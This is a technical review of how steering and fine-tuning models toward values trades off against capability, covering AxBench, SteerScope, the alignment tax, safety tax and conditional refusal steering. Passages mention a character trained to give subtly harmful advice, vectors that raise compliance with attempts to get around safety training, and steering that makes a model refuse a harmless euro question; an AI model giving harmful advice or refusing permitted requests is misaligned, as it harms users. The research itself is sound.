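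In the invented sweep below, an operator steers a model toward security and accepts drops of at most 0.10 in relevance (on a scale from 0 to 2), 3 points in mathematics, and 5 points in how often the model favours benevolence.

| Strength | Control | Relevance loss | Mathematics loss | Fall in benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.04 | 1.0 | 3 |
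| 3 | 79% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.35 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.90 | 30 | 16 |

The operator should choose strength 2, or try a few more settings between 2 and 3. Someone who hadn't measured benevolence would have chosen 3. At strength 5 even control falls, because broken text no longer expresses the value. *Beyond Multiple Choice*, the study of steered summaries, found the same pattern when steering toward a topic. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 and were lower at 5.

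When an operator tests many steering strengths and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the setting's true performance because it is partly due to luck. Suppose 14 strengths all have a true control success rate of 80%, and the operator tests each on its own 100 questions. The best of the 14 will score about 87% on average. Using the same questions for every strength reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the chosen setting then breaks a limit on the test set, the operator needs fresh questions to test a weaker one, because reusing the test set to choose a setting would make it a second development set.

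Each value needs its own sweep of steering strengths. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, summary quality held steady up to a strength of about 1.5 when the target was sentiment, but dropped substantially above 1 when the target was toxicity. A sweep may also show that no strength is worth using, as with the instruction-tuned models that barely responded to steering vectors in Macocco and colleagues' experiment.

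### Comparing methods at equal control

Steering strengths have no common unit, so comparing two methods at the same strength is meaningless. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested strengths from 0.2 to 5 for simple averaged vectors and from 10 to 1,100 for another method.

Comparing each method at its own best setting is fairer, but it can still give the wrong answer. In this invented example, method A looks three times as damaging as method B:

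| Method | Setting | Control | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its own best | 80% | 9 points |
| B | Its own best | 60% | 3 points |
| A | Weakened to match B | 60% | 2 points |

Method B did less damage only because it steered less. Method A is better when the two are compared at equal control. The tester can usually estimate a method's loss at a given level of control by interpolating linearly between the results at two neighbouring strengths. If A loses 1.5 points at 55% control and 2.5 points at 65%, it loses about 2 points at 60%.

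A tester can also hold the damage constant and compare how much control each method gives. Either way, the comparison covers only the range that both methods can reach. If method B never gets above 60% control, an operator who needs 75% can't use it, however little damage it does.

A prompt has no strength setting, so it gives a single point instead of a curve of control against damage. The usual way to compare it with another method is to check whether that method has a setting with both more control and less damage. If it does, that setting dominates the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt remains a reasonable choice, though a method that reaches higher control with more damage may be reasonable too.

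### Why a weak push can be cheap

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason to expect a range of weak steering strengths where the benefit outweighs the loss of ability. They argue that near zero, the benefit grows in proportion to the steering strength, while the loss grows with its square. Doubling a small steering strength should then double the benefit and quadruple the loss.

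They define alignment, B, as the probability of an answer that shows the desired behaviour minus the probability of one that shows the opposite, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness, P, is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. For a push of strength r, they prove two bounds:

B ≥ tanh(k·r + arctanh(B₀))

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + c²·r²/2))

B₀ and P₀ are the unsteered values, and k, a and c are constants that depend on the model and the question. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that is nearly straight in the middle. The theorem and its proof in the appendix differ by a factor of two in k, which changes the scale of the curve but not its shape.

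The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The change in the model's last layer grows in proportion to the strength.
- This change cleanly separates answers that show the behaviour from answers that oppose it.
- On unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to which answer is correct.

The square comes from the third assumption. A random push raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others, and to a first approximation these changes cancel. A remainder is left because raising a score adds more to an answer's weight than lowering it by the same amount removes, and this remainder grows with the square of the push's size.

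The table shows what happens if a model meets both bounds exactly. It assumes that the unsteered model shows the behaviour 25% of the time (B₀ = −0.5) and answers 60% of unrelated questions correctly, and that k = 0.5, a = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Strength | Shows the behaviour | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 57% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 33% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 14% |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 increases the behaviour score by 23 points and lowers accuracy by 3, while raising it from 4 to 8 increases the behaviour score by only 5 points and lowers accuracy by 19.

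Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained version away from harmful and racist answers and the chat version toward them. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn alignment with the intended behaviour from negative to positive in every case, with a loss of helpfulness they call "not too great". The probability of a correct answer on three MMLU subjects fell roughly along the predicted curve, and performance on a coding benchmark was also highest near zero steering strength.

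The theory predicted the shape of the curves better than their size. When Wolf and colleagues estimated k from the model's internal states, they got 0.1 to 0.4, but fitting the alignment curves required values of 0.5 to 3. So an operator can't calculate a safe steering strength from the formulas and has to test a range of strengths.

The second bound is also an upper limit on helpfulness, so a model could lose much more helpfulness than the curve shows and still satisfy it. The evidence that weak steering reduces helpfulness only slightly comes from the experiments, not the proof.

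The benefit also starts slowly in a model that firmly opposes the behaviour. The slope of the alignment bound at zero steering strength is k·(1 − B₀²), which is 0.75k when B₀ is −0.5 and 0.04k when B₀ is −0.98. Such a model needs stronger steering before its behaviour changes much, and by then the performance losses may have begun to grow.

For value steering, the weakest assumption is that the push affects answers at random. A push toward security probably doesn't act randomly on a question about savings, since it may consistently favour the cautious answer. If that answer is wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the push, leaving no range of weak pushes that do almost no harm. Yang and colleagues found signs of a consistent effect even on MMLU. Some weak pushes slightly raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Random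 disturbance would have done about the same harm in both directions.

### AxBench and the harmonic mean

The most common way to score steering with a single number comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the target concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

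score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly less than their ordinary average of 1.67. A single rating of 0 makes the score 0.

But the formula weights the three ratings equally. An answer that fully addresses the user's question but expresses security only faintly scores 1.5, the same as one that expresses security fully but only half addresses the question, even though most users would prefer the first.

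The score also doesn't measure task accuracy. A steered model would get the maximum score of 2 for savings advice that is fluent, relevant and cautious but has the effect of inflation backwards.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they drew ten instructions, used five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, and scored that strength on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning did not require choosing a strength. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

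| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.89 |
| LoRA | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to steer and detect the concept | 0.54 |
| Averaged vector, similar to CAA | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.17 |

Prompting did much better on the larger model (about 1.07) than on the smaller one (about 0.71). Averaged vectors scored low at both sizes.

Wu and colleagues also varied the steering strength and plotted concept scores against relevance. Relevance fell steadily as strength increased for every method. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score among the vector methods at any given level of relevance. This is stronger evidence for ReFT-r1 than its average score because it compares the methods when their outputs are equally relevant.

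The ratings behind these results are noisy. Five people each rated 30 steered answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini.

### Sparse-autoencoder features since 2024

Sparse-autoencoder features had attracted much attention as a way to steer models before AxBench showed that simpler methods could steer better, at least on small models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers published *Evaluating Feature Steering*, an early case study of the trade-off, in which they used such features to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Wolf and colleagues cite it as showing trends in alignment and helpfulness similar to their own, and Wu and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that stronger steering harms a model's capabilities.

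The choice of feature may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues relied on automatically written labels, which they acknowledge tend to describe individual words rather than broad ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised examples to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

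### SteerScope's 23 methods

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, released in October 2026, to measure the damage that AxBench leaves out. It has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answers express the target concept, and eleven measure side effects:

- language quality: relevance and fluency
- ability: MMLU, MATH, IFEval and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks
- safety and reliability: two measures of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions

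The other three metrics measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

To draw a single trade-off curve for each method, Yang and colleagues convert each side effect to a share of its scale and average the eleven:

composite damage = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A 0.4-point drop in fluency on the scale from 0 to 2 counts as 0.2 damage, as does a 20-point drop in MMLU accuracy. Improvements count as negative damage.

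The 23 methods tested on Gemma 2 2B and 9B included LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. No activation method gave more control than the better prompt without also causing more composite damage. Trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than vectors calculated directly from activations.

The strongest activation method was A-PSR, which trains a vector for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It is trained on answers to a steering prompt, so it partly imitates prompting. It raised concept expression by 1.30 out of 2 on the 9B model, with composite damage of 0.12, and by 1.20 on the 2B model, with composite damage of 0.11.

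A composite of 0.11 could mean a loss of 11 points on each of the eleven metrics, or a loss of 60 points on two of them and almost none on the rest. An operator who cares most about mathematics or refusals needs the separate curve for each metric. Some activation methods did beat the prompt on particular abilities.

### The same methods in other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the strengths they had chosen in English. Each cell in the table gives the change from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B in the same language, first for English and then averaged over the other four languages. "Averaged vector" is the same kind of method as in the AxBench table.

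| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Combined-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
| Averaged vector | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

In English, A-PSR has a higher combined score than the prompt, although it reduces relevance more than four times as much. Its stronger expression of the concept outweighs that loss in the harmonic mean. The combined score alone doesn't show this tradeoff, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the use.

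With the averaged vector, the model expressed the concept equally well in other languages, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. An operator who measured only control in Spanish would have missed these losses. The vector transferred better on the 9B model, where it kept 88% of its combined-score gain, compared with 46% on the 2B model.

A-PSR also needs more data. With the full 144 training examples per concept, it beat the prompt on both models, but with only 24 it fell behind. On the 2B model, A-PSR then raised the combined score by 0.63, compared with 0.79 for the prompt. The test questions differed from those used for the table, so the exact figures aren't comparable. Averaged vectors kept a larger share of their effect with few examples, but their effect was smaller to begin with.

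### How much weight SteerScope's result can bear

Giving all eleven side effects equal weight is arbitrary, since few operators would consider a point of fluency as important as a point of refusing harmful requests. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of these sets, no other setting dominated the prompt on either model. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B. The result doesn't depend much on equal weights, but an operator with one overriding concern could still have reason to prefer another method.

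They also chose each method's strength on the same English questions they used to evaluate it, which they acknowledge may inflate the results of methods with an adjustable strength. The effect is probably small, because they chose one strength per method based on thousands of answers. The prompt had no strength to tune, so this bias can't explain its good result.

The choice of layer may have hurt the simpler vectors. Yang and colleagues used layer 20, three-quarters of the way through the 2B model, for all methods that steer a single layer. In AxBench, the averaged vector scored 0.30 at layer 10 of that model and 0.18 at layer 20. Searching for the best layer for each method might have narrowed the gap.

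The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to values. The 500 concepts come from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, which includes topics and features of computer code. Expressing such a concept often means mentioning something the user didn't ask about, so some loss of relevance is almost unavoidable. A value such as security can affect which option a model recommends without changing the subject. Steering toward a value may therefore reduce relevance less than these figures suggest, while spillover onto other values, which SteerScope doesn't measure, may matter more. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

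Prompting results also depend on the wording. The winning prompt was worded differently for each concept, while the other was a fixed instruction to include the concept even where it made no sense. On the 9B model, the fixed instruction had a larger concept gain than the winning prompt (1.45 compared with 1.08), but it reduced relevance by 0.51 rather than 0.04. A-PSR had almost the same concept gain as the fixed instruction (1.41) and reduced relevance by only 0.20. An activation method can therefore keep answers more relevant than a badly worded prompt at a similar concept gain. Testing several wordings gives the operator a rough trade-off curve for prompting too.

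### Prompt and vector together

An operator can combine a prompt with a steering vector. *Beyond Multiple Choice* compared averaged vectors, prompts and the combination on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers at 11 steering strengths from −5 to 5, and the targets were topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

Vectors gave more control than prompts on small models. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a prompt for optimism raised the average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, prompts and vectors gave about equal control, and the prompts had almost no effect on quality. Vector strengths above 2 clearly damaged the summaries on every model, though larger models tolerated strong steering better.

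Combining the steering vector with prompting reduced the steering strength needed. Moving Gemma 3 12B's average sentiment to about 0.5 took a strength of about 1.5 with the vector alone, but a strength of only 0.5 when the prompt also included an instruction to be optimistic.

Adding a prompt to a steering vector can increase the damage if the vector's strength stays the same. On one Qwen model, summaries matched the reference texts less well with both than with the vector alone, especially at strengths above 1. But the combination needs a weaker vector to reach the same level of control, which usually more than makes up for the added damage, and the study concludes that the combination has the best trade-off at moderate strengths. Pan and colleagues had a similar result for their climate values when they halved the vector's strength. An operator who adds a prompt to a steered model should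 therefore repeat the strength sweep, because the old strength is probably too high.

The study also found that steering for sentiment had little effect on toxicity, but it did not test steering toward a value such as benevolence. It relied mostly on automatic measures, which, according to the paper, may miss subtle invented facts.

### Prompted values inside the model

A prompt and a steering vector may work well together because they change slightly different things. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares the values a model expresses when told to with those it expresses unprompted, mainly in two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

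One study generated answers to 26,334 real user messages related to Schwartz's values, both without a system prompt and with one instructing the model to prioritise a given value. GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. For each set, the average activations of the answers that didn't express the value were subtracted from the average activations of those that did. This gave two vectors for each value, an "intrinsic" one from the answers without a system prompt and a "prompted" one from the answers with it.

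Both vectors could steer the model's answers to a values questionnaire, and their effect was strongest in the middle layers. They overlapped, but each also had a part of its own. To isolate the intrinsic part, Han and colleagues subtracted everything that pointed along the prompted vector:

v_intrinsic only = v_intrinsic − (v_intrinsic · v_prompted / ‖v_prompted‖²) · v_prompted

They isolated the prompted part by swapping the two vectors. The part found only in the intrinsic vector made the model's wording more varied, while the part found only in the prompted vector made the model follow instructions more closely. It followed them more closely even in tasks unrelated to values, such as translation and attempts to get around safety training.

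A vector built from prompted answers may push the model toward obedience as well as toward the value. This could help an operator who wants firm control, but it could also make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Han and colleagues suggest that vectors built from unprompted answers are a better fit where natural and varied answers matter more. An operator choosing between the two should compare how they affect refusals at strengths that give equal control over the value.

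## What it costs to train a value into the model

An operator can halve the strength of a steering vector that turns out to be too strong. Fine-tuning has no such setting, because it permanently changes the weights and so affects every prompt. A gate can switch off the change only if the operator also keeps the original model running.

The results also depend heavily on how the model is trained. Fine-tuning was the weakest method in the ConVA experiment, while LoRA came close to prompting in SteerScope.

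### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability a model loses when developers train it toward preferred behaviour. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a study of reasoning models, defines it as a drop from the original model's performance:

tax = max(0, performance before training − performance after training)

The "tax" of training a value into a model is any loss in performance that results, so there is no tax if performance stays the same or rises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The first definition is more useful because it leaves open whether there is a loss, which can then be measured.

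A loss can occur because the same weights serve many skills. Each training step moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that best improves the preferred answers:

θ′ = θ − η·g_value

Here g_value is the gradient, the direction in which the error on those answers rises fastest. If g_other is the gradient for an unrelated skill, its error changes by approximately:

change in error = −η·(g_other · g_value)

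Training a value into a model also improves another skill when the gradients for the two point in similar directions, and worsens it when they point in opposing directions. Training on a narrow set of preferred answers does not correct this decline.

Training on a narrow set of examples can also give the model unintended habits. If all 1,000 training answers about security are three sentences long, the model may learn to stop after three sentences, even when a mathematics problem needs ten.

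### InstructGPT's losses

OpenAI measured the loss in general performance when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned the model on answers written by people. They then trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the second scored higher. People preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

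Reinforcement learning alone lowered several benchmark scores. OpenAI attributes such losses to training only on customers' tasks. To counter them, it mixed in updates that trained the model to predict text from its original training data. The table gives scores for the largest models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning only | With original training data |
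|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding the original data appears to help much less without the solved examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 in that setting. Training on human-written answers lowered the score to 15.8, and reinforcement learning without the original data lowered it further to 13.1. Adding that data raised it only to 15.2. Part of the overall loss may come from format, because DROP compares the model's words with a short reference answer, and a chatty answer scores badly even when it is right.

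### Safety training and reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can lose far more performance. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests. They used two datasets of 1,000 examples each and made five passes through each one. DirectRefusal pairs a harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought.

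| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but prevented fewer harmful answers.

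Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but in their results on two other models, a larger loss of accuracy did not bring a larger gain in safety. On LIMO 32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 8.1 points, while the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point and the share of harmful answers by 8.6 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage there because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so they resembled what the model being trained would have written anyway.

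The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of harmless text. If training on 1,000 short, fixed thoughts about cooking also cut reasoning accuracy by 31 points, the short thoughts would be the cause rather than the refusals.

### Character from a written constitution

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to take on characters, which are closer to values. They defined each of the 11 characters with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The "loving" character cares for all living beings, which resembles Schwartz's universalism. The "flourishing" character puts the good of humanity first, and the "misaligned" character gives subtly harmful advice.

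The training had two stages, both with LoRA:

1. A larger model answered questions while following the constitution. The researchers trained the smaller model to prefer these answers to its own.
2. The smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then trained it on these texts.

The table shows accuracy for two of the three models they trained.

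| Model and benchmark | Original | Loving | Flourishing | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.9% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WinoGrande | 72.6% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4% | 65.3% | 64.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 54.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WinoGrande | 59.5% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 73.5% |

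Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned character caused notable losses, and that these may be intended, since its constitution calls for misleading information. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by about 7 points with the two benign characters. Each score has a standard error of only 1.2 points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. On MMLU the standard errors are above 3 points. If we treat the scores as separate samples, even a 9-point difference could be due to chance, so the MMLU results can't rule out a moderate loss.

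All five benchmarks in the study scored the model on the probabilities it gave to fixed answers, without written reasoning, so they would not detect damage that builds up over a long solution.

The trained characters also persisted after a reply in a different style. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier could still identify the intended character, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.95. A judge model rated the trained models' answers as more coherent than those from activation steering in 78% to 94% of comparisons. However, the judge had also written the preferred answers in the first stage, so its ratings may have been biased toward its own style.

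Training toward a character changed traits throughout the model's personality. Maiya and colleagues had each of three models repeatedly choose between two traits from a list of about 150, then ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. The average rank correlation between the models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training toward a loving character. An operator who tested only for kindness would miss most of that change.

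### Training a model to follow a named value

Training can teach a model to prioritize whichever value the prompt names, rather than one fixed value. *RobotValues* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way to choose what a household robot should do when human values conflict, and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 78.0%. The model keeps this ability after training, but the user can still change the value, somewhat as an operator can change the labels in a conditionally pretrained model.

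Some of the improvement carried over to Schwartz's values outside robotics. When the prompt named one of them, the model chose the matching answer 53.5% of the time, up from 48.0% before training. These tests all measure control, so they don't show whether the model became worse at mathematics or writing.

### When training raises scores

Performance improved in several of these results, so a loss is not inevitable. With the original data mixed in, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag by 2.9 points. On TruthfulQA, the largest InstructGPT model gave truthful and informative answers 69% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3. With each of the two benign characters, Qwen scored more than 10 points higher on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

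Training can raise a model's benchmark score by teaching it the answer format the benchmark requires, without making it more capable. This may explain part of Qwen's large gain. A drop in score can likewise come from a change in answer format rather than a loss of capability.

### Separating the value from the training

To find out what the value itself costs, a tester should also train the original model on neutral answers. These should have the same prompts, length and format as the value answers, and the number of training steps should be the same. The total loss then splits into two parts:

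cost of training = accuracy of original − accuracy after neutral training

cost of the value = accuracy after neutral training − accuracy after value training

Suppose the original model scores 66%, and its average score is 62% after neutral training and 60% after value training. Four of the six lost points then come from training in general, and two from training in the value.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the tester should train each version with several random seeds. Suppose the three neutral runs behind that average scored 61.0%, 62.4% and 62.6%, and the three value runs scored 58.6%, 60.5% and 60.9%. A tester who ran each version once could have measured a drop as small as 0.1 points or as large as 4.0. Even with all six runs, the estimated drop is 2.0 points with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4, so training in the value may not have lowered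 the score at all.

The characters in Maiya and colleagues' study share a training recipe, so they partly serve as controls for one another. On Qwen, WinoGrande scores rose and TruthfulQA scores fell for all three, although the loving and misaligned characters are near opposites. This suggests that the recipe caused much of the change. On Llama, the misaligned character scored 11 points lower on MMLU than the loving one, probably because their constitutions differ.

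Testing checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, can show when performance begins to decline. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small InstructGPT for twice the usual time with three random seeds. On DROP and SQuADv2, its scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that as they trained OpenLLaMA 3B toward human preferences, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense accuracy rose before it fell. An operator who tests only the final model can't tell whether stopping earlier would have instilled most of the value with less loss of skill.

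### Steering during training

A vector can also limit what a model learns. Suppose a company wants to train a model on customer-service records in which the staff flatter customers. For such cases, *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), introduced preventative steering, which adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.

Adding a flattery vector during training can make a model less likely to learn flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that because the vector already supplies the flattery, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds the vector at one layer and at every token.

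The alternative is to train normally and subtract the vector whenever the model is used. Maiya and colleagues cite *Persona Vectors* as evidence that general ability, measured by benchmarks such as MMLU, falls as this kind of steering gets stronger. Chen and Arditi later recommended preventative steering because it preserves MMLU accuracy.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked that recommendation with data that teach sycophancy or hallucination. They trained three models at steering strengths from 0 to 3. Strength 0 is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so comparing the other strengths with it separates the vector's effect from the effect of training. Within each series of strengths, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points.

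Refusals changed far more. The table shows results for the hallucination data. "Harmful requests met" is the share of HarmBench safety test requests that the model fulfilled. The last column shows how much the trained model still hallucinated.

| Model | Harmful requests met, strength 0 | Harmful requests met, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
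| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector reduced harmful answers much more than it reduced hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that the vector partly prevented this. They measured safety only on the fine-tuned models, so we don't know how much the training weakened refusals. With the sycophancy data, the changes were smaller and didn't always make the models safer. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

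The study doesn't show whether steering works better during or after training. Tang and colleagues didn't measure MMLU for steering after training, and they applied that method to the original models, which barely showed the traits. Each result also comes from a single run. No study here has used preventative steering to keep conformity from rising when a model is trained toward security, though the method seems suited to such a test.

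### Replay of old data

The InstructGPT remedy is a form of replay, which mixes examples of old skills into the new training:

objective = reward for preferred answers + λ · average log-probability of old text

A larger λ protects the old skills more. Ouyang and colleagues found one setting that worked for all three model sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. They used eight times as much old text as new data, which doubled the training time.

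Replay protects only the skills that the replayed text covers. Lin and colleagues replayed four times as much old text as new data, but this was only about 0.03% of OpenLLaMA's original training data. Most developers don't publish their training data. An operator without it would need a substitute, such as the original model's answers to ordinary questions.

### A penalty on divergence

Another remedy penalises the model for moving away from its original answers. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π₀ the original model's, then:

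KL = average of log(π / π₀) over the trained model's answers

objective = average reward − β·KL

Suppose the original model recommends a cautious option 60% of the time, and the reward is 1 for that option and 0 for the alternative. The model that maximizes this objective recommends the cautious option 92% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.5, 80% when β is 1 and 71% when β is 2. The penalty that limits damage to the model's general performance therefore also limits how strongly the model adopts the value.

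The KL penalty compares the trained model with the original only on the training prompts, which may contain no algebra or translation. This could be why it worked less well for InstructGPT than replaying pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its default on their smallest model, but scores on the reading comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

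Evidence is mixed on how well divergence predicts lost skills. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it reliably predicted forgetting, whether the model was trained by reinforcement learning or on example answers. Models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less because they tended to stay closer to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across several models and datasets. A small divergence is a good sign, but it can't replace the benchmark tests.

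### Averaging the weights

An operator who has kept the original weights θ₀ can mix them with the trained weights θ:

θ_mixed = (1 − a)·θ₀ + a·θ

Scaling the weight change from training by a factor a gives the original model at a = 0 and the trained one at a = 1. The factor can be adjusted after training, somewhat like a steering strength. For a LoRA correction, scaling means multiplying the correction by a.

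Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and replay. All the methods reduced the alignment tax but lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging had the best trade-off in nearly every comparison, though replay preserved reading comprehension better. A KL penalty helped less than averaging.

They then used different mixing weights for the early, middle and late layers, chosen to keep the reward high. On Zephyr 7B, a model already trained on preferences, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

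Lin and colleagues recommend a = 0.2 to reduce the tax without hurting alignment. But under their formula, that setting keeps only a fifth of the change from training, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that did not fall. They may have reversed the two weights somewhere, so an operator should test a range of values for a, as they would for steering strength.

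## Reducing the damage from steering vectors

An operator can change a steering vector's strength, its direction and when it is applied, all without retraining the model. The right change depends on the problem. Even a very good vector can cause errors on an algebra problem that needed no steering, and a gate that applies the vector only to relevant prompts can prevent this. A gate can't help if the vector garbles the answers it is meant to affect.

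The studies in this section steered models toward or away from toxicity, refusal, emotions and personality traits. None used Schwartz's values, so the gains may differ for values such as security or benevolence.

### Steering only the inputs that need it

If steering lowers scores on unrelated tasks, the operator can switch it off for those tasks. ConVA's gate uses a separate value detector for this. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, read the decision from the model's own activations. Their method, CAST, works as follows:

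1. Collect prompts that should trigger steering and prompts that shouldn't, and record the model's average activations on each.
2. Find the direction in which these activations vary most. This is the condition vector.
3. Search for the layer and threshold that best separate the two groups.
4. In use, measure how closely the activations line up with the condition vector. If the result is on the triggering side of the threshold, add the steering vector from then on.

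In symbols, with a gate g that is 1 when open and 0 when closed:

h′ = h + g·α·v

Lee and colleagues used CAST to make models refuse harmful requests. In the three models with tabulated results, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 19–53% to 83–91%, while the rate for harmless requests rose by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Without the gate, the same kind of vector made a small Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate closed, the model answered, but it incorrectly gave the European Union as the first country.

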